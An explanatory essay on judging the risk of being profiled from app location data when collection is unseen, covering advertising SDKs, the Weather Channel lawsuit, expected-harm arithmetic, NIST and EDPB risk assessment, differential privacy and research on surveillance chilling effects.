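# Weighing the Risk of Being Profiled When the Extent of Data Collection Is Unknown

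## The decision and what is unknown in it

Profiling means combining data about a person to infer traits or predict behaviour. Advertisers use it to decide who sees which ad. Police and military forces have also bought data from phone apps, including location data, according to Privacy International's *Mobile App Monetisation*. People who are profiled seldom find out. So anyone who wants to avoid profiling, regulate it or sue over it has to decide how much the possibility matters without knowing whether profiling has happened.

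Take a free weather app that asks for the phone's location. Saying yes gets a forecast that follows the user around. Saying no means typing in the name of a town. Against that small convenience stands whatever happens to the location data afterwards, and here the user is missing nearly everything:

- What the app collects. Tapping "allow" settles that the app may read the location, but not how often it will, or how long anyone will keep the result.
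- Who receives it. This could be nobody, or the app's owner, or a long chain of companies the user has never heard of.
- Whether any of those companies combines it with other data into a profile.
- Whether anyone then uses the profile.
- Whether some later harm came from it. A person who gets a high insurance quote doesn't get a note tracing it back to a weather app.

In January 2019 the Los Angeles city attorney, Mike Feuer, sued the IBM-owned company behind the Weather Channel app. *L.A. Sues IBM's Weather Company over 'Deceptive' Weather Channel App* (Meyer, 2019) reports his claim that the app secretly took users' data for targeted marketing and hedge fund analysis. Feuer told reporters that the app could follow where people lived, worked and visited around the clock (Bloomberg Law, *Weather Channel App, IBM Settle L.A. Location Data Lawsuit*, 2020). Users had agreed to share their location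 in exchange for personalised forecasts, but according to the complaint, they did not know the company sold it on (Dazio, Associated Press). IBM told The Verge that it had always been transparent and that the claims were "baseless".

The two sides settled in August 2020. Among other changes, the company agreed to tell people that they could enter a location by hand instead, according to MediaPost's *Weather Company Resolves Location Privacy Battle In Los Angeles*. A city government with lawyers had spent more than a year and a half on one app, which had over 50 million users by its owner's count. The public got a clearer permission screen but was left with two incompatible accounts, and a single user is unlikely to find out more.

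### From collection to misuse

The data may go through three stages. *Collection* is gathering and storing data about a person, whether or not anyone looks at it. *Profiling* is combining that data, as described above. *Misuse* is any use of data or a profile that leaves the person worse off, for example through a higher price, a refusal, exposure or prosecution.

Apps often collect data through advertising. The developer of a free app adds a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made package of code from an advertising company, which fills the ad space and brings in money. *Developers* (Cohen and Budington, 2026), an investigation for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, identified several such kits whose makers openly acknowledge collecting and sharing location by default. Once a user lets an app read their location, EFF explains, every kit inside it can read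 it too without separate permission, often to within about 160 feet. The ad company then auctions the ad space and can broadcast the user's data to thousands of potential bidders in the process. Some bidders are data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, which joined the auctions partly to harvest users' data.

At the profiling stage, a broker joins those location points to other records, such as purchases and browsing, and sorts people into groups for sale. *A Health Privacy 'Check-Up'* (Geoghegan and Winters, 2025) lists groups such as "diabetes" and "likelihood of having anxiety". Brokers are guessing who belongs in each group, and a wrong guess can sell as well as a correct one.

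PhillyVoice's *Your phone knows you're at the doctor, and data brokers do, too* (2026) describes a possible case of misuse. Chris McQueen finished treatment for leukaemia a year and a half before the article appeared, but kept seeing ads for juice cleanses and Mexican clinics, including during visits to the oncologist. McQueen and other patients believe that brokers follow phones to clinics, infer an illness and sell the inference to companies with unproven cures. If they are right, the case involves all three stages. But McQueen can see only the ads, and can't tell from the phone whether they came from tracking or from something else, such as a web search about leukaemia.

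Data can be misused without being made into a profile. A thief with a broker's raw location records can see where someone sleeps, and brokers do get hacked, as Gravy Analytics was in 2025. But plenty of data may sit on a server for years without harming anyone.

"I am probably not being profiled" can therefore mean three different things. It might mean that the app probably isn't passing the location on, which is a claim about collection and is less certain than it sounds for a free app that contains advertising code. It might mean that the data goes somewhere, but nobody would bother to do anything with the data of one ordinary person among millions. That is a claim about profiling, and it assumes that a person would have to do the work, when software can sort millions of people about as easily as one. Or it might mean that a profile exists but nobody will ever use it to do harm. This may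 well be true of most people most of the time, but it isn't evidence for either of the other claims.

In symbols, for harm that runs through a profile:

P(misuse) = P(collection) × P(profiling, given collection) × P(misuse, given profiling)

If misuse is very unlikely, the overall risk is very small, even when collection is certain. So someone can be right that misuse is improbable and still be quite wrong about how much data has left the phone. The claim "I am not being profiled" can also stop being true without any further action by the user, because a broker that keeps today's data can build the profile next year.

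### Expected harm, risk and ambiguity

The usual way to weigh a possible loss is to calculate the *expected harm*, which is each possible outcome's probability times its severity, added together. Suppose a courier leaves a parcel on a doorstep, with a 2% chance of a theft that loses £50 and a 10% chance of rain that does £5 of damage. The expected harm is 0.02 × £50 + 0.10 × £5, or £1.50. No single delivery loses exactly £1.50, but the figure can be compared with the price of preventing the loss. On these numbers, it is worth paying £1 to have the parcel held safely indoors, but not £3.

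The sum needs probabilities, which are not always known. In the narrow sense used here, *risk* is a situation in which the probabilities are known. For example, a person who holds one of the 500 tickets in a fair raffle has a 1 in 500 chance of winning. *Ambiguity* is a situation in which the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, or are known only as a range. Someone buying a second-hand car with no service history knows that it may break down within the year, but not whether the chance is 5% or 40%.

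*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions in one experiment. Its 610 participants chose whether to let an AI shopping assistant personalise its recommendations, knowing that this could bring extra costs later. In the privacy versions of the task, those costs came from a leak of their data to a pricing algorithm. Some participants learned that the chance of a leak was 30% (risk), while others learned only that it was between 10% and 50% (ambiguity).

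The weather app user is worse off than either group, since nobody offers even the range. Erlei and colleagues point out that users of most AI systems rarely observe the real probability that their data will leak and that someone will then misuse it. They have only partial information from the provider, press reports that may conflict with it, and vague warnings. Most privacy choices therefore involve ambiguity, and arguably a deeper uncertainty, because the definition of ambiguity assumes a complete list of outcomes and few people installing a weather app would expect their data to be used for hedge fund analysis.

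### Why users lack the facts

The most obvious reason people don't know how much data is collected about them is that they can't see it happening. *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information*, a 2015 research review by Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, puts this first among the sources of uncertainty about privacy, noting that people rarely know clearly what information others have about them, how others use it, or what the consequences are.

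Even an app's developer often doesn't know the extent of its data collection. The Gravy Analytics hack revealed thousands of apps that may have been sources of the broker's data, and when journalists contacted the developers, many said they had never dealt with the company. Documentation can also be wrong. The developer guidance for BidMachine, an advertising kit, stated that the kit did not collect precise location. EFF monitored the network traffic from two Android apps containing the kit, a QR code scanner with more than 50 million downloads and a speedometer with more than 10 million, and saw both send precise coordinates to a BidMachine address. Neither app asked for consent to this sharing or listed location in its app store entry as data it might share. BidMachine corrected its guidance after EFF contacted it.

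An outsider with the right equipment can therefore find out something, and the findings aren't always bad. EFF also read the published code of another kit, Verve's HyBid, and confirmed the company's statement that it blurs locations before using them. But EFF examined only a handful of products, which it picked because their makers admitted to sharing location by default. Its findings show that hidden sharing happens in popular apps, but not how often it happens across all apps, which a user would need to know to estimate a probability.

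Better disclosure would help users judge how their data is used now, but would help much less with how it will be used later. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* that this kind of ignorance explains much of the reported gap between how much people say they value privacy and how readily they give data away. Cofone notes that the chance of harm depends on what companies do with the data after they get it. That chance rises each time a company shares the data, sells it or is hacked, and users have no say once they have handed it over. Even a perfectly informed user would have to guess at the risk, because other people will make some of the relevant decisions later.

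People also lack facts that they could look up but mostly haven't. *Privacy and Rationality in Individual Decision Making* (Acquisti and Grossklags, 2005) reports a May 2004 survey of 119 people, who were on average 24 years old and all had some higher education. More than two thirds put the chance that a stranger could identify someone from a date of birth, sex and postcode at 50% or less. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had estimated that 87% of Americans could be identified this way. Asked who besides the buyer and the shop held data about an online card purchase, about a third answered "nobody", forgetting their own bank. The sample was small and habits have changed since 2004, but in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that Cofone cites, 67% of American adults said they understood little or nothing of what companies do with their data.

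Severity, like probability, is hard to estimate. The harm from identity theft can be measured in money, but the harm from strangers knowing one's life history cannot, and people are unsure how much they mind it. Acquisti and colleagues describe research in which people were asked sensitive questions, sometimes with a credible promise of confidentiality. The promise often made them less forthcoming rather than more, apparently because it reminded them of a privacy concern they had not been thinking about.

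### Whether to count it at all

That leaves three questions. Should expected harm count in a decision when its probability is unknown? If so, how could anyone estimate the expected harm? And if the estimate is low, does that justify ignoring the harm?

One argument for counting an unknown risk is that leaving a harm out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. After the EFF findings, zero is hard to defend, at least for the collection stage. People who buy second-hand cars without service histories don't treat the missing history as proof that the car is sound. People can also compare some risks without knowing their exact probabilities. If Cofone is right that every transfer adds to the chance of harm, then of two weather apps that are otherwise alike, the one that sends data to fewer companies is the better choice. Ignoring unknown probabilities would also give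 companies a reason to disclose less, because telling people less about their data practices would reduce the harm officially counted against them.

The objection is that an expected-harm calculation is unreliable if its probability is invented. If the chance of a £1,000 loss is 1 in 100, the expected harm is £10; if it is 1 in a million, the expected harm is a tenth of a penny. Without grounds for preferring one figure to the other, the result only reflects what the person doing the calculation already felt. Cofone, whose argument about transfers supports the other side, also thinks it often unrealistic to suppose that people can attach precise probabilities to future events. There are unknown harms in withholding data too. Acquisti and colleagues observe that keeping purchases private may protect a shopper from price discrimination but also make them miss useful offers. A user who refuses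 location access might miss a storm warning, and the probability of that is just as obscure. Someone who counted every harm they could not rule out would find it hard to justify owning a phone. Knowing that more transfers are worse is enough to rank two similar apps, but deciding whether to give up the local forecast requires knowing how much worse.

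## The expected harm of being profiled

Someone deciding whether to keep the free weather app can take the earlier chain of probabilities, start it at the sale of the data and multiply it by the loss:

expected harm = P(data sold) × P(profile built, given sale) × P(misuse, given profile) × loss

The figures in this example are made up to show how to calculate expected harm. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone sells the user's location data this year. If that happens, there is a 25% chance that a buyer builds a profile from it, and a profile has a 2% chance of leading to misuse. Misuse costs the user $5,000 on average. The expected harm is then 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.02 × $5,000, or $10 a year.

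The 25% is the chance that a company profiles a person given that it has paid for that person's data. This is higher than the chance that a broker profiles a random member of the public, because companies usually buy data to use it. Using the lower figure would make the answer too low, because it would count the rarity of sales twice.

The $5,000 average can also conceal large differences between cases. For example, nineteen people could each pay $1,000 too much for insurance while a twentieth loses $81,000 to a fraudster. Most of the average would come from that single case, and a small survey of victims could easily miss cases like it. The formula also leaves out misuse of raw data, so the user has to calculate a separate product for that and add it to the first.

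### What a precaution saves

Now suppose that a paid weather app costs $20 a year and sells no data. Its price is more than the $10 of expected harm, and switching to it might not remove all of that harm, because the user's other apps may be selling much the same location data. Switching might only halve the chance of a sale, from 40% to 20%, which would reduce the expected harm from $10 to $5. The $5 difference is the *marginal harm*, the part of the expected harm that a given choice adds or a given precaution removes. This is the figure to compare with the price, and here the user would be paying $20 to avoid $5 of expected harm.

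The answer changes if misuse is more common. At 10% instead of 2%, the expected harm is $50, the paid app removes $25 of it, and switching is worthwhile. The break-even point is the value of m at which

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × m × $5,000 = $20

which gives m = 0.08. The user no longer has to know the chance of misuse, only whether it is above or below 8%. The same trick works for the loss. With misuse back at 2%, the paid app is worth buying once the loss exceeds $20,000, and a person hiding from a violent ex-partner would put it far higher than that.

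How much one precaution reduces the risk depends on how likely the data is to get out some other way. Say the weather app has a 25% chance of selling the data, the other apps together have a 20% chance, and the two are independent. The chance of at least one sale is 1 − (0.75 × 0.80), or 40%, and dropping the weather app lowers it to 20%. But if the other apps had a 90% chance of selling, dropping the weather app would lower the total only from 92.5% to 90%. People then have a reason to do nothing, because no single app is worth replacing while the others stay, even if replacing all of them would be worthwhile.

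### How official methods do the sum

Official methods for assessing privacy risk also use a probability and a loss, although they seldom put the loss in dollars. In *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems*, Brooks, Garcia and colleagues (2017) set out the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) model for US federal agencies. It describes risk as "typically a function of" the harm an event would do and the likelihood of the event. The final text doesn't tell agencies to multiply the two, but NIST (2015) multiplied them in slides from the drafting stage.

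The event here is a "problematic data action", meaning anything a system does with personal data that causes a problem for people. NIST wanted a new term because privacy problems often come from systems that are working as intended. Smart electricity meters, for example, can reveal what people do at home, and a security assessment would probably miss this because it looks for intruders. Similarly, the Los Angeles complaint about the weather app was about a company deliberately selling data, not losing it.

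NIST defines likelihood as the probability that the action becomes a problem for a typical person whose data the system handles. Agencies can estimate it from similar cases elsewhere, or from surveys and focus groups. Impact is the size of the cost or harm, which NIST admits is hard to assess consistently because only individuals feel it, and they feel it very differently. It suggests that agencies use some of the effects on themselves as stand-ins, such as legal costs, lost trust, people's reluctance to use the service and poor staff morale.

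These stand-ins work badly when people can't see what happens to their data. Someone who never learns why an insurance quote was high won't sue or complain, so the organisation's costs stay at zero even though the person pays the higher price. Cronk and Shapiro (2021), in *Quantitative Privacy Risk Analysis*, describe how the American retailer Target hid the effects of its profiling. Target was inferring from purchases which customers were pregnant. It began disguising the baby products in its mailings, so fewer customers had awkward moments at home, but it kept using their data in the same way.

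Rijo's *DPIA* (2026) explains that Article 35 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written review of the risks, before it handles data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, adopted a standard form for these reviews in March 2026. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) has a row for each risk, with columns for likelihood, severity, the resulting risk level and whether that level is acceptable. The organisation fills in the table for the system as planned, and again after adding any extra safeguards. The difference between the two shows how much the extra safeguards reduce the risk, so it serves as a measure of marginal harm, though usually in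 words like "high" and "low".

The EDPB's accompanying guidance, the *Explainer* (2026), gives the usual formula as "Risk = likelihood × severity", often on scales of two to five levels. Organisations may then adjust the result, for example upwards if the data is very sensitive or the people are children or patients. The EDPB also departs from strict multiplication by accepting that a risk may be unacceptable because its severity is very high, however unlikely it is.

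Both methods are still changing. The EDPB adopted its form for public consultation, and organisations may use a different method. Version 1.0 of NIST's broader Privacy Framework also defines privacy risk by likelihood and impact. NIST (2026) promised version 1.1 for this year, but it was still a draft on 5 November, according to Centraleyes' *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (2026).

### The objection that the inputs are guesses

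An organisation that chooses its own likelihoods can get almost any result it wants from a risk assessment. Rijo cites FC Barcelona, which rated 14 of 17 risks as low and was still fined under Article 35. One case doesn't show that organisations usually underrate risks, but they have a clear incentive to do so.

Even honest assessors can produce misleading scores. Cronk and Shapiro point out that many methods, including NIST's own worksheets, use a ten-point scale without meaningful criteria for each score. Multiplying such scores can hide large differences in expected harm. Suppose a likelihood score of 2 means 1 in 1,000 and a 3 means 1 in 10, while a severity score of 2 means $1,000 and a 3 means $2,000. A risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6, as does a risk with likelihood 3 and severity 2, but the expected harm is $2 in the first case and $100 in the second.

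Cronk and Shapiro's answer is to use real units and to be open about the uncertainty. They adapt a method from information security called Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which splits likelihood into four parts that are easier to think about:

- how many opportunities someone has in a year to violate people's privacy
- how likely they are to take one
- whether they have the skill and resources to succeed
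- how hard the safeguards make it

For each part of the estimate, the analyst gives a range and a most likely value instead of a single figure. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times. In an illustration with made-up numbers, spammers in one run send 103,029 emails, of which 62,458 bother someone, wasting 41,356 seconds in all. Two more runs give totals of 37,004 and 82,297 seconds wasted. After enough runs, the analyst can see how much the harm could plausibly vary.

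This is an improvement, but if the ranges are wrong, the results will be too, and Cronk and Shapiro concede that scoring the severity of a privacy violation remains subjective. For the weather app, if each of the three probabilities could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the expected harm could be anywhere from $1.25 to $80 a year. The paid app would save between about 60 cents and $40. Its $20 price falls inside that range, so the calculation doesn't settle which app to choose.

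Rough numbers can still be good enough for ranking risks. NIST reports that organisations piloting its model found new privacy risks, decided which to deal with first and explained them to senior managers. This is fairly weak evidence, because NIST was judging its own product. A better argument for using rough numbers is that anyone who keeps the free app to save money because "it's probably fine" is already guessing. If the other figures are right, they are acting as if the chance of misuse were below 8%. Writing that number down at least lets other people challenge it.

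### What goes into the loss

The $5,000 has to represent many kinds of harm. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) sorts privacy harms into seven types. The examples in this table are hypothetical and involve location data.

| Type of harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Physical | A stalker finds out where someone lives |
| Economic | An insurer charges someone more because of where they drive |
| Reputational | Colleagues learn about visits to an addiction clinic |
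| Psychological | Someone becomes anxious after finding their movements for sale |
| Autonomy | A casino sends offers to a recovering gambler who is walking past |
| Discrimination | A recruiter hides job ads from people who attend a mosque |
| Relationship | A patient stops confiding in a doctor whose app shared their visits |

Some of the autonomy harms on Citron and Solove's list, including chilling effects, can occur even if nobody misuses the data, so this chain leaves them out.

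Of the seven, only economic harm is naturally measured in dollars. Cronk and Shapiro would leave the others in their own units, such as years in prison or number of people embarrassed. That avoids putting a made-up price on a person's liberty, but it also means the user can't subtract the price of the paid app from the harm it prevents. With misuse at 2%, the paid app lowers the yearly chance of misuse from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, so the user can instead ask whether it is worth $20 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of a stalker turning up at the door. Many people could answer that without assigning a dollar value to being stalked.

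Citron and Solove also stress that many privacy harms, such as annoyance or inconvenience, are small for each person but affect millions of people, so the same risk can look trivial to a user and serious to a regulator. Across the Weather Channel app's 50 million users, an expected harm of $10 each would come to $500 million a year. Reducing one user's expected harm by $5 doesn't justify a $20 subscription, but doing so for all 50 million would justify a rule against selling location data if the rule cost less than $250 million a year. A regulator can also apply the rule to every app at once, and so remove more of the harm than any one person could by switching.

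### "Nothing to hide"

People who say they have nothing to hide are in effect assuming that being profiled would do them no harm. If they are right, their expected harm is zero whatever the probabilities are.

A common reply to people who say they have nothing to hide is to ask whether they have curtains, or would mind handing over their credit card bills. Solove, in *The Nothing-to-Hide Argument*, thinks this refutes only a weak version of the argument. A more careful person will answer that they meant the sort of data a government is likely to gather, that hardly anyone will see it, and that preventing terrorism matters more. Solove calls this version "formidable".

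Solove answers that it still covers only one or two kinds of loss, mainly the exposure of secrets. Suppose someone buys a book about cancer and, separately, a wig. Neither purchase reveals much, but together they suggest chemotherapy. Solove calls this problem *aggregation*. It also complicates the calculation for the paid weather app, where a second leak of the same data added little harm, because a second leak of different data can do more damage than the first.

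Records can also mislead. Solove imagines a novelist who is researching a character and buys books on making methamphetamine. The purchase records don't show why the novelist bought them, so the novelist looks like a drug manufacturer. People often can't see or correct such records, and whoever holds them may later use them for a very different purpose. An official could then bar an innocent person from flying or freeze their bank account.

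These are possibilities, not counts of actual cases, so they show that the loss is above zero but not how large it is. The law professor Ann Bartow, whom Solove cites, thinks privacy advocates need to show real damage to people's lives beyond "feelings of unease". Solove replies that privacy harms usually build up like pollution, through many small acts, and that people who only count disasters will miss most of them. Someone could accept this and still support a surveillance programme because its benefits are greater. Solove treats that as a separate argument, which is harder to make because it requires weighing the loss instead of assuming there is none.

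### Innocent people who get flagged

Mistakes are common when software searches a large population for something rare. In Scientific American's *Viagra ads and NSA watch lists*, Simon and Smit imagine an algorithm that compiles a no-fly list. It catches every terrorist and clears 99.99% of everyone else. Even so, if fewer than 1 in 10,000 people are terrorists, most people on the list will be innocent.

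Take a population of 100 million that includes 1,000 terrorists. The algorithm flags all 1,000. It also flags 0.01% of the other 99,999,000 people, which is about 10,000. The share of the list that is innocent is therefore

10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 1,000) ≈ 91%

A real algorithm would probably do worse, because it would have to learn from the few terrorists already on record, and any small group of people has things in common by chance. Simon and Smit suggest that the members of such a group might all happen to like yellow shirts and put mustard on their cheese sandwiches.

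An innocent person's expected harm depends on their chance of ending up on the list, which is 1 in 10,000. If being on it costs $50,000 in lost work and legal fees, the expected harm is $5. The 91% is the chance that someone already on the list is innocent, so it isn't used in this calculation.

So even people with nothing to hide face some expected harm. It is small for one very accurate list but grows quickly with more lists and less accurate software. Simon and Smit also describe an advertising algorithm that wrongly picks 1 in 100 of the people who don't want Viagra. A person who went through a hundred independent checks with that error rate would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. An unwanted ad does almost no harm, but a fraud check that was wrong as often would lock many honest customers out of their accounts.

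### Differential privacy

One technique can limit marginal harm without any estimate of how likely misuse is. *Differential privacy*, which the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, is a mathematical guarantee about what an organisation releases from a set of personal data, such as a statistic or a map. The organisation adds random noise, so that the release would probably look much the same whatever any one person's data said. More exactly, take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. For any set S of possible results:

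P(result in S, using D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, using D′)

The organisation chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's data can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. The same limit applies to the likelihood of anything people do with the result. If the release would create $10 of expected harm for someone whose real data wasn't in it, using their real data could raise that to at most $11.05, a marginal harm of $1.05. Calculating the dollar amount requires an estimate of the baseline harm, here $10, but the 10.5% limit holds however common misuse is and whatever else readers of the release already know.

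A company can meet the guarantee by having phones randomly reverse some of their answers. Suppose it wants to know what share of its users visited a clinic last month. Each phone gives the true answer with a probability of 52.5% and the opposite answer with a probability of 47.5%. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.105, which is the limit for ε = 0.1. A "yes" from one phone is almost no evidence that its owner visited a clinic. But the company knows how often answers are reversed and can correct for it, so with a million phones it could estimate the true share to within about two percentage points.

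The guarantee covers only the harm that a person's own data adds. If a release shows that people living near a certain factory are often ill, an insurer may charge all of them more, including those who gave no data. Repeated releases weaken the guarantee because the values of ε add up. Ten releases at ε = 0.1 allow a factor of about 2.7, compared with 1.105 for a single release, and a year of daily releases at that level would leave no meaningful limit.

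This protection helps only if the data holder applies it. A company can add noise to the statistics it publishes while keeping the exact records, which it can still sell or lose to a hacker. Advertisers bidding to reach a particular phone want to know where it is, and location data noisy enough to meet ε = 0.1 would be nearly useless to them. The companies that profit most from selling individual data therefore have the least reason to use the technique.

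Noise is also hard to verify, because nobody can tell from a single published figure whether it contains any, or how much. If the phone adds the noise before sending anything, an expert can at least inspect the app's code, as EFF did with HyBid. NIST published guidelines in 2025 for evaluating differential privacy guarantees and has proposed a public database of systems that use differential privacy. But entries would be voluntary, and a company that sells raw location data is unlikely to submit one.

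## Effects and wrongs that occur without misuse

The calculation for the weather app included only losses from misuse, so the expected harm is close to zero if misuse is rare enough. But people who think someone may be watching change what they do, and they are worse off for it even if nobody is watching. Some philosophers also hold that secretly watching or profiling people wrongs them even if they never suffer any loss from it.

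### The panopticon

In the 1780s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison called the panopticon. Its cells form a ring around a central tower, where an inspector sits behind blinds. The inspector can see into every cell, but the prisoners can't see the inspector, so they never know whether anyone is looking at them.

Suppose there are 100 prisoners, and the inspector looks into one randomly chosen cell at a time. A chat with a neighbour is worth £1 to a prisoner, and the punishment for it is as bad as losing £200. If the prisoners could see where the inspector was looking, 99 of them could chat safely. Since they can't, each faces a 1 in 100 chance of punishment for every chat. That is an expected loss of £2 for a gain of £1, so all 100 keep quiet, and they would do so even if the inspector went home without their knowing.

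This works only because the prisoners know about the tower. A hidden camera that nobody suspects has no effect on how people behave.

Unlike Bentham's prisoners, who know the rules, people online seldom know which searches or purchases someone might later hold against them, so they may avoid lawful things that nobody would have minded. This is a *chilling effect*, in which people who think they may be watched hold back from lawful speech, reading or association. It can happen offline too. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (Penney, 2025) describes Chula Vista, a Californian city where police have sent out drones about 20,000 times since 2018. A resident who hears one overhead can't tell where its camera is pointing. Some residents say they feel constantly watched, and others are afraid to use their own backyards.

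### Searching and reading after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed PRISM, a programme that gave the agency access to data from Google, Facebook and other internet companies. PRISM had been running for years without the public knowing, so researchers could compare what people did before and after they learned that the government might be watching.

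In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Marthews and Tucker looked at Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. Independent raters had scored how sensitive each term was, including whether searching for it might get someone into trouble with the government. In the United States, searches for terms rated risky in this way fell by about 5%, according to Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*.

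Google supplies this data only as an index, so it is hard to say how many searches disappeared. The news also reached everyone at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. Some people may have made the same searches elsewhere. Mark Rosso and colleagues found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track people, rose after June 2013. DuckDuckGo was tiny compared with Google, so switching probably explains little of the fall, although the people who switched may have been those making the most sensitive searches.

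*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) used actual page views published by Wikipedia to track monthly traffic to 48 English-language articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Together, they averaged 2,775,709 views a month before the disclosures and 2,249,095 afterwards, a fall of 19%.

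Those averages could be misleading if readership was already rising or falling, so Penney also fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. The gap between them at June 2013 was a drop of 995,085 views, about a third of May's total. The article on Hamas distorted this figure because its readership rose sharply during two wars in Gaza, from about 72,000 views in a normal month to 1.2 million in July 2014. Without that article, the drop was 693,617 views, or 24%. Views had been growing by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures and shrank by about 26,000 a month afterward.

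Views of all English Wikipedia articles fell by 15% in the same month, so the disclosures could explain a drop of only about 10% in views of the terrorism articles, and perhaps less. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to those articles, and the drop as they lost interest by the summer would look just like a chilling effect. Penney added comparison groups of less sensitive articles to help separate such causes, but acknowledges that a true control group was impossible.

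The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker still. The change in the long-term trend isn't significant if the Hamas article is included. Penney had good reason to leave it out, but a conclusion about permanent damage shouldn't depend on one article out of 48. Sören Preibusch, who studied Bing searches and the use of the anonymous browser Tor from May 2013 to January 2014, found that people's behaviour changed at first but soon went back to normal.

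### Experiments

Experiments avoid the control-group problem because researchers can randomly choose who is reminded of surveillance. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff told some of her 255 American participants that the NSA monitors what citizens do online. All 255 then saw a made-up Facebook post about US air strikes on Islamic State and said how willing they would be to comment on or share it. The reminder made people who thought surveillance was justified less willing to speak if they believed that most Americans disagreed with them. But 255 people is a small sample for a finding that depends on a combination of attitudes, and saying you would comment on a fictional post is different from commenting on a real one.

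In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues followed 827 Swiss internet users for six weeks. Each participant received 19 notifications, each with a news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, there was a 70% chance that both the notification and the article mentioned data tracking; otherwise neither did. For example, one ordinary article covered abortion bans in US states, while the tracking version was about women deleting their period-tracking apps because of the bans. Everyone saw both kinds of article, so the researchers could compare each person's answers on different days.

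After reading an article about tracking, people rated their comfort with sharing an opinion on the subject 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. They were also less likely to look the subject up or to answer a personal question about it. If someone would otherwise have had a 50% chance of doing each, the chance fell to about 47% for searching and 44% for answering.

These effects are small. Comfort with sharing opinions rose by more than 0.17 points during the study anyway. People who happened to see more tracking articles were a little less comfortable searching overall, but not clearly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal details. However, most people saw between 11 and 15 of these articles, so exposure varied little and any effect would have been hard to detect. Some of the reticence may have been sensible. A woman who learns that prosecutors might want her period-tracking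 data has learned about a particular danger, and she may be right to keep quiet about it online.

Fear of surveillance is more reasonable in Kazakhstan, where the government monitors social media and represses dissidents. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people there. Some read that the government might be able to see what they did online, others read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group read neither. Karpa then asked whether joining protests for political change, helping Russia avoid sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine were justified. Karpa also asked a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week.

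The surveillance reminder raised the share of people who chose "prefer not to answer" by an average of 3.3 percentage points across the three political questions, but had no effect on the harmless question. Most of the change came from the protest question, where refusals rose by about 4 points from 28.6%. The increase was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among those who didn't. Karpa suggests that the first group knew better which topics were dangerous, but also that many in the second group may already have been staying silent. The promise of encryption made no measurable difference.

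When researchers ask people whether surveillance has changed their behaviour, the reported effects are much larger. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested data from more than 87 million Facebook profiles. Penney reports a survey of over 2,200 American social media users a few months later, in which 42% said the scandal had changed what they did on Facebook. People may exaggerate such changes, or forget them within weeks. But experiments may understate the effect, because even their control groups live with tracking. Participants who stopped discussing politics online years ago won't become quieter after reading another article about tracking, so the experiment won't detect the effect on them.

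### Fear of punishment or pressure to conform

American lawyers were arguing about chilling effects long before any of this evidence existed. In *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, Schauer (1978) gave what became the standard account, that people stay silent because they fear punishment and can't be sure a court would find their speech lawful. Schauer doubted that anyone could prove how often this happens, since there is no record of what people decide not to say. He argued that if wrongly silencing a lawful speaker does more damage than wrongly letting an unlawful one speak, the law should lean towards protecting speech even without proof of how often people stay silent.

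In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), Penney thinks this account gets the psychology wrong. People often don't know the law and seldom weigh risks against benefits in this way, and research on crime finds that the threat of punishment is only a weak deterrent. Penney proposes instead, and develops in the 2025 book, that people who feel watched and are unsure how to act do what they think others approve of. On this theory, surveillance changes what people say as well as how much they say, and it has more effect when the threat is personal.

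Stoycheff's results fit this theory quite well, since the people who held back thought they were in the minority. Karpa's fit it less well. If people under surveillance conform, more of them should have said that protesting was unjustified, presumably the answer the Kazakh government prefers. Instead, both that answer and "justified" became slightly less common, and more people refused to answer. Some people may still have switched to the safer opinion while others went silent, and we can't tell from the totals. But the totals look more like the result of people avoiding trouble, as Schauer would expect.

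Penney also says that research has moved from whether chilling effects exist to how they work. That seems right for small, immediate effects, which the experiments show fairly clearly. But nobody has measured how much lawful speech a surveillance programme suppresses over several years, and a calculation of expected harm would need that figure. Schauer's doubt still applies there, and some courts continue to call these effects speculative.

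### False beliefs and warnings

As far as anyone knows, no official read the answers to Karpa's survey. The people who refused to answer out of fear still lost the chance to give their opinion. A belief in surveillance can therefore do harm even when it is false, and the earlier formula needs another term:

expected harm = P(misuse) × loss + cost of holding back

The first term depends on the actual likelihood of misuse, but the harm from holding back depends on how likely people think misuse is. Suppose a man finds a lump but doesn't look it up because he believes insurers buy search histories. If his search engine sells nothing, the first term is zero, but he may still get his diagnosis three months late.

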